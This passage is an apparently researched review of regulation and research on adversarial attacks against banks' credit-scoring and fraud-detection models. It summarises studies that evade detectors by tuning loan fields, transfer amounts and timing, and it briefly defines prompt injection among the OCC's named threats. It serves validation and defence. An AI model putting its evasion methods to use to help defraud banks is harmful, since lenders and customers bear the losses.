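The agencies withdrew several older documents on the same day. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists among them a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the money-laundering statement has no replacement, so those models now fall under the general guidance.

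How much testing a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model, which a bank can measure by portfolio size. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that manage financial risk or help meet a regulation rank higher. A bank could reasonably skip an attack test on a model that chooses which customers get a leaflet, but skipping the test would be harder to justify for a model that approves loans without human review.

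Validation has three parts, and an attack test contributes more to some than to others.

| Part of validation | What the bank examines | What an attack test can add |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The model's design, assumptions, data and development tests | Whether decisions depend on fields that outsiders can alter, and how small a change is enough |
| Outcomes analysis | The model's outputs compared with what happened | Very little, because nobody has lent money on the altered records |
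| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change | Which fields to watch, and a test to repeat after retraining |

Outcomes analysis needs real outcomes, which an attack test doesn't produce. The tester changes a defaulter's stated income and assumes, usually sensibly, that she would still have defaulted. A bank could get real outcomes for similar cases by finding approved borrowers whose stated income later proved false and checking how many defaulted.

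The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get the model changed. This matters for attack tests because whoever picks the settings can influence the score. If the developers ran PGD with ten steps and no restarts, a validator should rerun it with stronger settings before relying on the result.

The agencies also expect banks to validate models from outside suppliers, but acknowledge that a supplier may keep its code and methods secret. The bank then can't run PGD on the model itself. It can still run attacks that need only the model's scores or decisions, if its contract allows enough queries, or it can ask the supplier for a test report and check the altered records.

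The guidance doesn't mention adversarial tests. Its examples of model testing include running the model on records that developers didn't use to build it, running it on data from a later period and comparing it with other methods. A bank can choose to add attack tests on the grounds that validation should identify a model's limitations.

### Small input changes in the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) came closer to describing an attack test. Its tests included showing that a model is "robust and stable", checking its behaviour over a range of inputs and trying extreme values. Where appropriate, banks were also to use sensitivity analysis, making small changes to inputs and checking that the output stayed within an expected range. According to the agencies, an unexpectedly large jump in the output could mean that the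 model was unstable, and changing several inputs at once could reveal unexpected interactions.

Sensitivity analysis and attack tests can give different results for the same applicant. The earlier applicant, who has four features and a default probability of 0.638, is declined because the bank's cut-off is 0.5. A validator who changes one feature at a time by 0.1 gets a probability of 0.590 for income, 0.602 for rent, 0.609 for debts and 0.578 for credit in use. No single change reverses the decision or looks alarming. FGSM changes all four features at once by the same amount, and the probability falls to 0.461, which is low enough for the bank to approve the applicant.

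Extreme-value tests and attack tests check for different weaknesses. A validator might enter an income of €10 million to see whether the model gives an absurd answer. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack method, makes small changes to a real application. A model can handle the €10 million sensibly and still approve a borrower it should reject if she overstates her income by €2,000.

The 2026 guidance has no passage on small input changes or extreme values. Orrick describes the new text as shorter and less specific about how a bank should carry out its checks. A validator who wants time for an attack test can no longer cite a recommendation for similar tests, and has to argue from the general aim of finding limitations.

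The loss is smaller than it seems, though, because SR 11-7 never clearly called for PGD tests. It appeared two years before the work that made gradient attacks well known. Its discussion of robustness is mostly about market conditions, unusual inputs and unstable calculations, and it doesn't mention anyone altering an input on purpose.

### Text models and the generative AI exclusion

The April guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces new text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as starting a payment. It covers other kinds of AI, so it can apply to one model but not to another that does the same job.

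FinBERT labels headlines but doesn't write text, so it appears to fall within the guidance. GPT-4o is a generative model, so it falls outside the guidance even when a bank uses it only to label the same headlines. If a reworded headline fools both models, only the FinBERT result is evidence about a covered model. The guidance doesn't define "generative", so a bank has to classify each model itself and should record its reasons.

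Some systems combine a generative model with a traditional statistical one. For example, a generative model might extract a borrower's income from her letter, and a logistic regression might then use that income to score her. Only the scoring step clearly falls under the guidance, but a misleading letter can lead the generative model to extract the wrong income, which can change the score and the loan decision. A useful test would alter the letter and check whether the final decision changes.

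On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework that its examiners can use to review banks' AI systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order, and says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than to other models. It refers readers to the April guidance for those other models.

Under the framework, controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says an agent that follows simple rules but can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four example risk tiers. The lowest is for tools under human control with no exposed customer or financial data, and the highest is for systems with significant autonomy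 that can affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that no tier comes with a fixed set of controls.

Greenberg Traurig lists adversarial testing among this framework's ways to show that controls still work, along with red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC reasons that ordinary validation may not be enough for a system whose answers vary, that changes often or that relies on another company's model. Another National Law Review article lists the threats the OCC names, including prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the system reads, and model extraction, where an attacker copies a model.

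If a model's answers to the same input vary, an attack can look more successful than it is. Suppose a generative model has a 5% chance of changing its label each time the bank reruns it on the same headline, whatever the headline. An attack that tries 35 rewordings per headline and counts any flip would then appear to succeed on about 83% of headlines by chance ($1 - 0.95^{35}$). In practice, random flips probably cluster in ambiguous headlines, so the real figure would be lower. A tester can deal with this by running the original and the successful rewording many times each, and counting a flip only if the most common label changes.

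The two US documents don't match the available attack methods very well. PGD is most useful for neural networks that score loans or payments, but the April guidance, which covers those networks, doesn't mention attacks. The other document does, but it mainly covers systems for which a perturbation budget of 0.1 standard deviations has no meaning.

The framework also imposes no requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that most of the framework's wording is permissive, describing what a bank "may" or "could" do. It also calls the OCC the first federal bank regulator to publish an AI-specific framework. A state-chartered bank supervised by the FDIC therefore has no equivalent document for its generative models. The April guidance tells banks to rely on their own risk management for anything it excludes.

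In April the OCC also said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". They don't seem to have published it by the end of November 2026. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports on a different request, which the FDIC has published, about how the agency should examine banks' IT systems, including banks' response to AI-related cyber threats. That request isn't about validating credit or fraud models.

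### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III includes in that class systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. A model that scores companies is not high-risk under this entry, which covers only individuals.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. "Robustness" has a narrower meaning here than in machine-learning research. It covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people. Deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity, and the Act requires measures "where appropriate" against adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A noise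 test that imitates typing errors is therefore evidence of robustness in the Act's sense, while a PGD test is evidence of cybersecurity.

It isn't clear which paragraph covers a dishonest loan applicant. The cybersecurity paragraph is about "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. An applicant has permission to fill in the form, but not to lie on it. If courts or regulators decide that she isn't an unauthorised third party, her false income figure might still count as an inconsistency under the robustness paragraph. A bank can cover both readings by including false applications in its tests and describing them plainly.

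Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't specify an attack method, budget or pass mark. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the bank itself if it develops a credit model and puts it to use under its own name. If the bank buys the model, the supplier is normally the provider and must describe in its instructions the level of robustness and cybersecurity it tested. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

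None of these duties apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

### The UK principles, the Treasury framework and NIST's taxonomy

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations in 2023 in supervisory statement SS1/23. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The statement has five principles, which cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The last is the most useful for attack tests, because under it a bank should have procedures ready for a model that performs badly, including restrictions on its use. The regulator can ask a bank how it meets the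 principles, although SS1/23 isn't law and doesn't prescribe adversarial tests.

The US Treasury released a risk management framework for AI in financial services in February 2026. Market Realist's *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* describes it as an adaptation of NIST's general AI risk framework that emphasises accountability, transparency and resilience and is flexible enough for institutions of different sizes. The article is mainly about an engineer at a data-security company, so it is weak evidence of what the framework contains. It also reports that NIST sought comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing and validating AI systems.

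Banks can use NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to describe their attack tests. It separates attacks on predictive models from attacks on generative ones, then classifies them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage at which the attack happens. For example, a PGD test on a credit model is a white-box evasion attack on a predictive model. Describing tests this way makes it easier to see gaps, such as when a bank has tested evasion thoroughly but never considered poisoning. The taxonomy is voluntary and doesn't define how much robustness is enough.

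The EU AI Act is the only law among these documents. The table shows how the US documents and the Act would probably treat the types of model in this field.

| Model | US document that mainly applies | High-risk under the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for individuals | April 2026 guidance | Yes |
| Credit score for companies | April 2026 guidance | No |
| Payment fraud detection | April 2026 guidance | No, the Act makes an exception |
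| Money-laundering alerts at a bank | April 2026 guidance | Not listed |
| FinBERT labelling headlines | April 2026 guidance | Not listed |
| Generative model labelling headlines | OCC framework, at banks that the OCC supervises | Not listed |
| Neural network forecasting prices | April 2026 guidance | Not listed |

The Act treats credit models as high-risk but not payment models, even though a fraudster has at least as much reason to attack a payment model as a borrower has to attack a credit model. It classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, and a wrongly refused loan can do a person lasting harm. A bank that wants to limit its own losses should therefore not rely on the Act's list when choosing which models to test with attacks.

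### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a validator receives this finding from a test team: "PGD at ε = 0.1 lowers default recall from 0.76 to 0.65." Default recall is the share of future defaulters that the model declines. Niewzwaag and colleagues measured a similar drop for logistic regression on Lending Club loans. In this invented case, the model is a neural network that decides on online loans of €10,000 each. Of the 20,000 people who apply each year, 2,000 would default, and the bank loses half of every defaulted loan.

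The validator first assesses materiality. The network approves about €150 million of loans a year and no employee reviews its decisions, so the finding deserves a thorough follow-up. The network declines 1,520 of the 2,000 future defaulters without an attack and 1,300 under attack. The 220 extra approvals would cost the bank €1.1 million, in addition to the €2.4 million it loses on the 480 defaulters the network approves even without an attack. This estimate assumes that every future defaulter alters the application as effectively as PGD does.

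The bank's model for setting credit-card limits also uses stated income, so one false entry could lead to two wrong decisions. SR 26-2 includes this kind of shared dependence in "aggregate risk", and the validator adds the card model to the list for testing.

The validator then checks whether applicants could make the changes. The test report gives the budget in standard deviations, so 0.1 means €2,000 of yearly income and €40 of monthly rent. It also shows that PGD changed the card balance and the share of credit limits in use. Both come from a credit bureau, so the validator asks the team to freeze them and run the attack again. Recall now falls only to 0.72. With twice as many steps and several restarts, it falls to 0.71, and the validator uses this figure because the search was stronger. The estimate is now 100 extra bad loans a year, which would cost €500,000.

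Only two fields are left, and anyone can guess that a higher income and a lower rent will help, so it hardly matters here that no applicant has the network's gradient.

Existing controls reduce the estimate further. Of the 100 borrowers, 60 receive their salary in an account at the bank and pay their rent from it. The bank uses those amounts instead of the ones on the form, so these borrowers' false entries have no effect. The other 40 apply through a comparison website, and nobody checks their figures. They account for up to €200,000 of the loss.

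When a test shows that a model is unreliable in some circumstances, the bank can change the model, rely on it less, limit its use or develop a new one. SR 11-7 listed these four responses, and they remain sensible although the guidance has lapsed. Adversarial training would change the model, but the bank would have to validate the new version from the start, and the new version might only have learned to recognise the old attack. The validator decides to limit the model's use on the website.

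Under the new limit, the network can automatically approve a website application only if a small lie couldn't have changed the result. For each approval, the bank's system lowers the income by up to €2,000 and raises the rent by up to €40, in small steps, and tries every combination. If the network would decline any of these versions, an employee asks for a payslip and a rental contract before the bank pays out.

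If an applicant exaggerated her income by at most €2,000 and understated her rent by at most €40, her true record lies within the range that the system searches. If the network would have declined that record, the search will detect this without anyone having to know who lied, though it can miss cases that fall in the small gaps between its steps.

Suppose the rule sends 900 approvals a year to staff, at €15 each. That costs €13,500 a year, less than the €15,000 the bank would lose on three bad loans. Some honest applicants close to the cut-off will wait longer for their money, and the bank should check whether they come disproportionately from one group.

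The team then tests the whole process, including the new rule. At the old budget of 0.1, no altered website application gets an automatic approval that the true figures wouldn't have got. But at 0.2, the same 40 borrowers get through again. This is expected if higher income always lowers the network's estimate of risk and higher rent always raises it, because half of each lie satisfies the new rule and the other half changes the decision. The rule has doubled the size of the lie a borrower needs, to €4,000 of income and €80 of rent, but hasn't removed the weakness.

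The validator approves the network on these terms and adds two conditions. Staff must check the income of 100 randomly chosen website borrowers every quarter, because the bank does not know how many people overstate their income by €4,000. The team must also repeat the attack whenever the bank retrains the network, adds a field that applicants fill in or starts selling loans through a new website.

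### Should there be a pass mark?

A bank could avoid much of this work by setting a pass mark, such as a default recall of at least 0.70 under PGD. The main advantage is that nobody can lower the standard after seeing the result. Without one, if a product is due to launch next week and recall under attack is 0.68, the people who want to launch will argue that 0.68 is good enough. A pass mark also makes it easy to compare versions of the same model.

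Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. From December 2027, a bank that develops its own credit model for individuals will need such thresholds, although the Act leaves the bank to choose ones that suit the model's purpose.

A pass mark on recall alone would have worked badly in the invented case. The network scored 0.65 with four changeable fields, 0.72 with two and 0.71 after a stronger search. With a pass mark of 0.70, for example, the same network would have failed the first test and passed the other two. A developer could also get a pass by running the attack for fewer steps or with a smaller budget, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

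Chance also affects the result when the test set has few defaulters. If it contains 200 and the model would decline 73% of all defaulters under attack, measured recall will fall below 0.70 about one time in six. The same mark would also allow different losses at different lenders. A fall in recall from 0.76 to 0.71 costs the invented bank up to €500,000 a year before its other controls, but a lender with loans of €500 would lose only €25,000 on the same number of applicants.

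The US agencies leave these choices to the bank. SR 26-2 refers to performance thresholds that the bank has set, and says results outside them may call for a change to the model. SR 11-7 warned that a single test is rarely enough.

It is better to fix the test in advance and leave the response to judgement. The bank would write down which fields can be changed, the budgets in euros and the attack settings, and decide who runs the test. It would also set a yearly loss that triggers a full review, for example €250,000. The network in the example would have exceeded that limit, with a loss of €500,000, and the validator would then have decided how to respond. A validator who accepts a model whose estimated loss is still above the limit should record the reasons, so that the next reviewer can check whether they still hold.

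## From laboratory attacks to lending and payment systems

A laboratory attack usually starts with a complete record and a model that the tester can query without limit. In a bank, the model is one step in a longer process, and an attacker has to get through all of it. Some of the other steps make an attack much harder, but others have little effect.

### An online loan application

An applicant overstates her income on a lender's online form. The lender first applies fixed rules, such as refusing anyone whose tax number doesn't match their name. It then fetches her credit-bureau record and may check her income against her bank account. The model scores her only after these checks. The lender then applies more rules, such as a limit on the loan relative to her income, and may have an employee review the file before paying out.

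| Part of the process | Does it lower the risk? | How an attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden model parameters | A little | Train a substitute, study a leaked or vendor model, or recruit an employee |
| Few applications per person | Yes, against attacks that need thousands of queries | Spread the attempts over many identities |
| Yes-or-no answers | A little | Use the quoted interest rate as a substitute for the score |
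| Verified income | Yes, strongly | Forge a payslip, or find a lender that doesn't check |
| Credit-bureau data | Yes, against ordinary applicants | Build up a credit record under an invented identity |
| Fixed rules | Yes, against crude lies | Stay just inside the limits |
| Human review | Only for files that reach an employee | Aim for an automatic approval |

Hiding a model's parameters gives limited protection because attacks often transfer from one model to another, as the loans altered to fool VIME did. If several lenders buy the same vendor's model, someone who learns how to pass at one lender can try the same method at the others.

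Query limits are a bigger obstacle, but how strict they are depends on the product. Some lenders quote a personal interest rate before the customer formally applies. If the rate rises with the estimated risk, a visitor can enter ten different incomes and see how each affects the rate. A broker who submits hundreds of genuine applications a year can also learn what gets approved without raising suspicion.

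Delayed feedback hurts the lender more than the attacker. An applicant who reports a false income may learn within minutes whether it got her approved, while the lender may wait a year for her to miss a payment. Even then, the lender can't easily tell whether she lied about her income or lost her job.

### A card payment

A fraudster with stolen card details tries to buy a €600 laptop online. The bank applies its rules, calculates features from the card's history and scores the payment with a model. It then approves or declines the payment, or asks the cardholder to confirm it in an app. If the bank always asks for confirmation when a payment comes from a new device, the fraudster needs the cardholder's phone or has to talk the cardholder into confirming, even if the model scores the payment as low risk.

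The fraudster learns at once whether a payment is approved, but a wrong guess can make the card unusable. Black-box attacks test variations of one record, whereas each stolen card has its own history, so an approval on one card reveals little about the next. A criminal group with 200 stolen cards and three attempts on each could send 600 payments, but only three of them would test the same card.

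The model may also change while the attacker is studying it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that researchers developed most attacks against static systems, while bank fraud detection works on a continuous stream of data. Regular retraining can make an attacker's copy of the model outdated, but it can also help the attacker if undetected frauds poison the next model's training data.

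### How one payment changes the next one's features

Features that summarise a card's history, such as the average amount in the past week, change with every payment, so a fraudster can alter them by making purchases.

In this invented example, a card has been used for four payments in the past week, averaging €50. A fraudster makes two smaller purchases before trying to buy a laptop.

| History before the laptop purchase | Payments in the past week | Average amount | €600 as a multiple of the average |
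|---|---|---|---|
| No extra purchases | 4 | €50 | 12.0 |
| One purchase of €150 | 5 | €70 | 8.6 |
| Another purchase of €200 | 6 | €92 | 6.5 |

The laptop now looks less unusual for this card, but the number of payments has risen by half. That increase may raise the fraud score. The bank also scores the two earlier purchases and could block the card at either one.

A laboratory test misses the attack if the mutability mask freezes the average. If the test instead lets PGD change the average freely, PGD may set it to a value that no series of payments could produce together with the other features.

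In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks by altering the payment itself and then recalculating the features that depend on it. Most of the group worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. In their example, a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including 100 on the current payment. If the attack cuts that payment to 50, the hourly total must fall to 1,150.

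Changing the time of a payment makes its features harder to recalculate, because different earlier payments then fall within the past hour or day. Recalculating everything exactly would have made training too slow, so the group estimated the new values. For busy merchants, they used the merchant's average figures at the new time. For cards with few payments, they trained separate models to make the estimates. They dropped the features that these models estimated badly, which hardly affected the fraud model's performance.

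### Feedzai's experiment

Melo and colleagues used about 34 million online card payments from a payment network, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The sample included every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others, so fraud was rarer in the full data than in the sample. They trained a boosted tree model on ten weeks of payments, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the following six. Before any attack, it caught 58% of frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate payments.

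They measured each attack by its cost to the fraudster instead of its distance in scaled features. After interviewing fraud experts, they set these costs on a scale where making every change to the fullest extent costs 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network connection, for example through a VPN | 3 |
| Apparent location | 4 |
| Time of the payment, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
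| New card with similar details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The attacks used the model's scores but no gradients. Random search tried 500 combinations of changes per fraud and succeeded on about 20% to 80% of the frauds, depending on the budget. Two methods that improved one feature at a time did worse than random search at almost every budget. The best method tried changes to every feature at each step and kept the most useful change.

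Switching to another card was especially effective because it resets the history the model uses. A fraudster would probably do this anyway once a card stopped working. The cost limit therefore allows some behaviour that is better described as a second fraud than as a small change to the first.

For adversarial training, the group attacked 5% of the frauds in the training data, updated the model and repeated the process. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a bank can't handle many more alarms than that. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's score by about 30%, and the strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing. The adversarially trained models largely avoided these losses, but scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model on unaltered payments.

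Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many fraudsters would make such changes. Roughly, if it prevents a 30% loss on disguised frauds but causes a 7% loss on the rest, it is worthwhile once more than about 19% of frauds are disguised. If the loss on the rest is only 4%, the break-even share is about 12%. These shares cover only additional disguises, because the unaltered data already includes the tricks fraudsters were using at the time. The paper doesn't estimate how common additional disguises are.

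### An attack on a bank's overdraft model

In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues attacked a model used by BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment exceeds a customer's account balance, the model either approves an overdraft or recommends rejecting it. An employee reviews the rejections and can overrule them, but approvals go through automatically, so human review doesn't stop the false approvals an attacker wants.

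The model, a random forest of 500 trees, had processed over 400,000 requests in 30 months and had an AUC of 0.88 on test data. Each request has 46 features, and the researchers judged that an attacker could change 16 of them. They tested the real model with real customer data on the bank's internal server, so the attacks never went through the payment system.

They first tried three existing attacks. They ran two of them, PGD and C&W, on a neural network trained to copy the forest's decisions. The third works directly on the trees.

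| Attack | Success rate, ignoring the rules | Success rate with valid records |
|---|---|---|
| Tree attack | 74.9% | 0% |
| PGD | 17.3% | 0% |
| C&W | 80.0% | 0% |

Every record that changed the model's decision broke rules that real records must satisfy. The bank didn't allow the researchers to publish its features, but they describe comparable rules, such as that a customer's debt ratio must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income. With the bank's rules built in, the tree attack produced valid records for 0.2% of requests and changed the decision for 25.9%, but it still never did both for the same request.

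CoEvA2, the researchers' own method, is an earlier version of the evolutionary search MOEVA. It looks for a record that minimises

$$2p + d + \frac{100}{a} + 1000v$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for rejection, $d$ is the distance from the original record, $a$ is the requested overdraft and $v$ measures how badly the record breaks the rules, with the quantities put on comparable scales. The weights make validity the first priority and a large overdraft the second. The team tested the search on 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected.

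| Result | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Valid record | 58.9% |
| Model approves the record | 27.1% |
| Both | 17.2% |
| Both, with an overdraft above 1,000 currency units | 8.45% |

The last row represents about 340 requests. The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but most of these are probably variations on the same few hundred requests, because each search keeps 40 candidates and 340 times 40 is 13,600.

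An outsider couldn't run this search on the live system because, with 40 candidates and 10,000 generations, it needs at least 200,000 scores per request. The full test took about 24 days. The successful records were also far from the originals, at an average distance of about 0.9 compared with 0.10 for PGD, and the search had raised their overdrafts to the largest amount the system allows. A rule that sends unusually large overdrafts to an employee might stop many of these attacks.

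### What retraining changed

The researchers then added 4,000 of the successful examples to the training data, labelled as requests to reject, and retrained the forest. When they ran CoEvA2 again on 4,000 different requests, it found no valid adversarial examples. They concluded that the system had become immune to their attack.

That conclusion holds only for this attack with these settings. Since the successful examples asked for the maximum overdraft, the retrained forest may have learned only to reject such requests. A search for an approved overdraft of €5,000 might still succeed. The paper also doesn't report how many honest requests the retrained forest rejects.

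A later test by some of the same researchers suggests that a stronger search attack can still succeed after a model is retrained. Simonetto and colleagues retrained a neural network for Lending Club loans on about 94,000 examples from the MOEVA attack. The attack's success rate fell from 97.5% to 82%, and to 77% when they also added engineered rules that a record had to satisfy. The model and data differed from the bank's, so this doesn't show how the bank's system would respond to MOEVA.

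Ghamizi and colleagues suggest running the two forests side by side and treating a request that only the old one approves as a likely attack. Whether such a request is likely to be an attack depends on how rare attacks are. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the forests also disagree in this way on 1% of honest requests, about 100 honest requests would be flagged for every attack.

### Imitating a customer's bank transfers

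Two studies from the Politecnico di Milano consider an attacker who has infected a customer's computer with malware. The attacker can see past transfers and send new ones in the customer's name, but can usefully vary only their amount and timing, because the money has to go to the attacker's own account or to someone who will pass it on.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on Banksealer, which compares each transfer with the customer's habits and ranks the most suspicious ones for bank staff. Part of Banksealer adds up the customer's transfers and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the usual average by more than one standard deviation. It also limits the number of transfers per day and per month.

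An attacker who knows this can steal the difference between the alarm threshold and the amount the customer transfers herself. If she usually transfers €2,000 a month with a standard deviation of €600, the threshold is €2,600, so in a month when she sends €2,000, the attacker can take up to €600 without triggering the alarm. Each fraudulent transfer must also have a low enough risk score, which Banksealer calculates by multiplying the amount by a measure of how unusual the transfer is.

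The study treats this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker steals as much as possible while staying within all the limits. The attack hid a considerable number of frauds, although Banksealer detected up to 80% at a false-alarm rate below 10%. Bank staff might not be able to use that setting because, according to the study, they can check only 1% to 5% of transactions. The dataset contains about 80,000 transfers a month, so a 10% false-alarm rate would mean about 8,000 unnecessary checks a month.

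### How much does inside knowledge help?

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The study used two sets of real transfers, from 2012–13 and 2014–15, each covering more than 50,000 customers. The bank had no labelled frauds, so the researchers worked with its experts to create artificial ones.

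The attacker trains a substitute model on old bank data, generates possible transfers and sends only those that the substitute classifies as legitimate. The three simulated strategies range from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The detector flags the most suspicious 1% of transfers. Ranges in the table cover the three strategies, and "ordinary frauds" are the artificial frauds in the validation data.

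| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Missed when the attacker doesn't know the features | Missed when the attacker knows the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 52–65% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 85–93% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 73–93% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 100% |
| Active learning, which uses feedback from staff | 10% | 54–84% | 64–90% |
| Banksealer | 89% | 75–95% | Not tested |

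The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some results are lower. In one test, the active-learning system missed 45% of frauds when the attacker had the bank's training data but didn't know the features.

Knowing the features helped the attacker little, probably because the attacker already had old transfers from the same bank and a month of the victim's history. Banksealer's high figures are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because it also missed 89% of ordinary frauds. The researchers had kept the bank staff's settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious. The attack made a large difference for the random forest.

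An attacker with full knowledge of the model evaded every detector 100% of the time. This was guaranteed, because the attacker had an exact copy of the detector and sent only the transfers that the copy accepted. The share of planned transfers that the copy accepted is more informative. It was 31–39% for the random forest and 97–99.5% for logistic regression, so the random forest leaves much less room for fraud.

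An attacker who knows more about the model doesn't always steal more. With transfers of €15,000, a fully informed attacker got €7.7 million past the random forest, while one who didn't know the model or its features got €8.1 million past it. The informed attacker gave up some transfers to avoid detection, whereas the other took more risks. The bank detected at least one fraud against 68% of the less informed attacker's victims.

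The simulated losses are probably too high because they include every missed transfer, apparently even those sent after the bank has already detected a fraud against the same customer. A real bank could freeze the account at the first alarm. The researchers also doubt that criminals could easily use the method, since banks guard their data and the risk of detection is high.

The study also tried gradient-based attacks. With a simple gradient method, 99.3% of the altered frauds fooled a neural network, but only 16.1% also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. These attacks changed the summary features directly, which only someone inside the bank could do. Choosing a suitable amount and time worked better against the random forest in the main tests, although those tests used different data.

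### What applicants and fraudsters already do

Some loan applicants misstate their incomes without using an algorithm. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005*, Mian and Sufi (2017) compared incomes on US mortgage applications with those that residents of the same areas reported to the tax authority. In some areas, incomes on applications grew much faster, which they attribute largely to false statements. Some of the difference could also arise if home buyers earned more than their neighbours.

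Synthetic identities are a more elaborate fraud. A criminal combines real and invented details, such as a child's social security number and a false name, and applies for small amounts of credit. After months or years of repaying on time, the criminal has built a good credit record for the invented person, borrows as much as possible and disappears. A test that freezes all credit-bureau fields can't find a model's weakness to this fraud. A perturbation budget doesn't describe the fraud well either, because there is no honest application to compare with the false one.

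A field experiment in Kenya measured how people respond when they know a scoring rule. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a smartphone app modelled on those that offer small loans based on phone data. The app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to different rules. Participants changed their behaviour to earn more, and the researchers used their responses to estimate how hard each kind of behaviour was to change.

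In a simple version of their model, a participant earns $w$ for each unit of change $d$ and bears a cost of $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. The best choice is then

$$d = \frac{w}{c}$$

Suppose the app pays 6 shillings for each extra text message sent or call received. If $c$ is 0.5 for messages and 3 for calls, the participant sends 12 extra messages but arranges only 2 extra calls. FGSM would change both by the same scaled amount.

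The researchers estimated how hard different behaviours were to change, then used the estimates to build a rule that accounts for this gaming, for example by relying less on behaviour that is easy to change. This rule predicted better than a standard model when participants knew how the rules worked. Participants stood to gain small payments rather than loans, so people might try harder to deceive a real lender.

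### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They want researchers to define threat models more precisely and consider what an attack costs. Melo and colleagues relay a similar objection to white-box tests, that real attackers don't have the model and can make only a limited number of attempts before the system blocks them.

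The banking evidence largely supports this view. In Feedzai's test, changing to another card was among the most effective tactics. The Milan attackers did well by choosing amounts and times, and the Kenyan participants needed only to know the rule. A bank that spends its whole security budget on defences against PGD would remain exposed to these simpler attacks.

The argument is weaker as an objection to testing. A bank has its own model and can use gradients to find fields with a large effect on the score, even if an attacker would find them by trial and error. If a small change in stated rent often turns a rejection into an approval, the bank should know about it. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) makes a related case for using adversarial methods to validate and explain retail credit models. Hashemi and Fathi worked at Borealis AI and Royal Bank of Canada, so interest in such tests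 extends beyond universities.

A gradient doesn't include what each change would cost an attacker, so the bank has to add that. Suppose one change lowers the fraud score by 0.05 and costs 4 on Feedzai's scale, while another lowers it by 0.30 and costs 33. The first lowers the score more per unit of cost (0.0125 compared with 0.0091), so a fraudster may prefer it if it is enough to bring the score below the threshold.

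None of the studies discussed here documents a criminal using a gradient-based attack on a live bank model. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed research papers rather than criminal cases, and Paladini et al. (2023) note that only a small fraction of research shows that adversarial attacks are feasible in fraud detection. The closest example is a live test run by researchers, Cartella and colleagues.

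This lack of public evidence doesn't establish that such attacks never happen. Banks have little reason to publish successful frauds, and the attacker's method may leave no trace. A payment of €487 looks the same in the bank's records whether the fraudster calculated the amount or guessed it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for 21 of the 61 attacks they reviewed, so tools are also available. A bank could search its records for series of applications that differ only in one or two fields and stop after an approval, but a person trying different incomes by hand would leave the same pattern.

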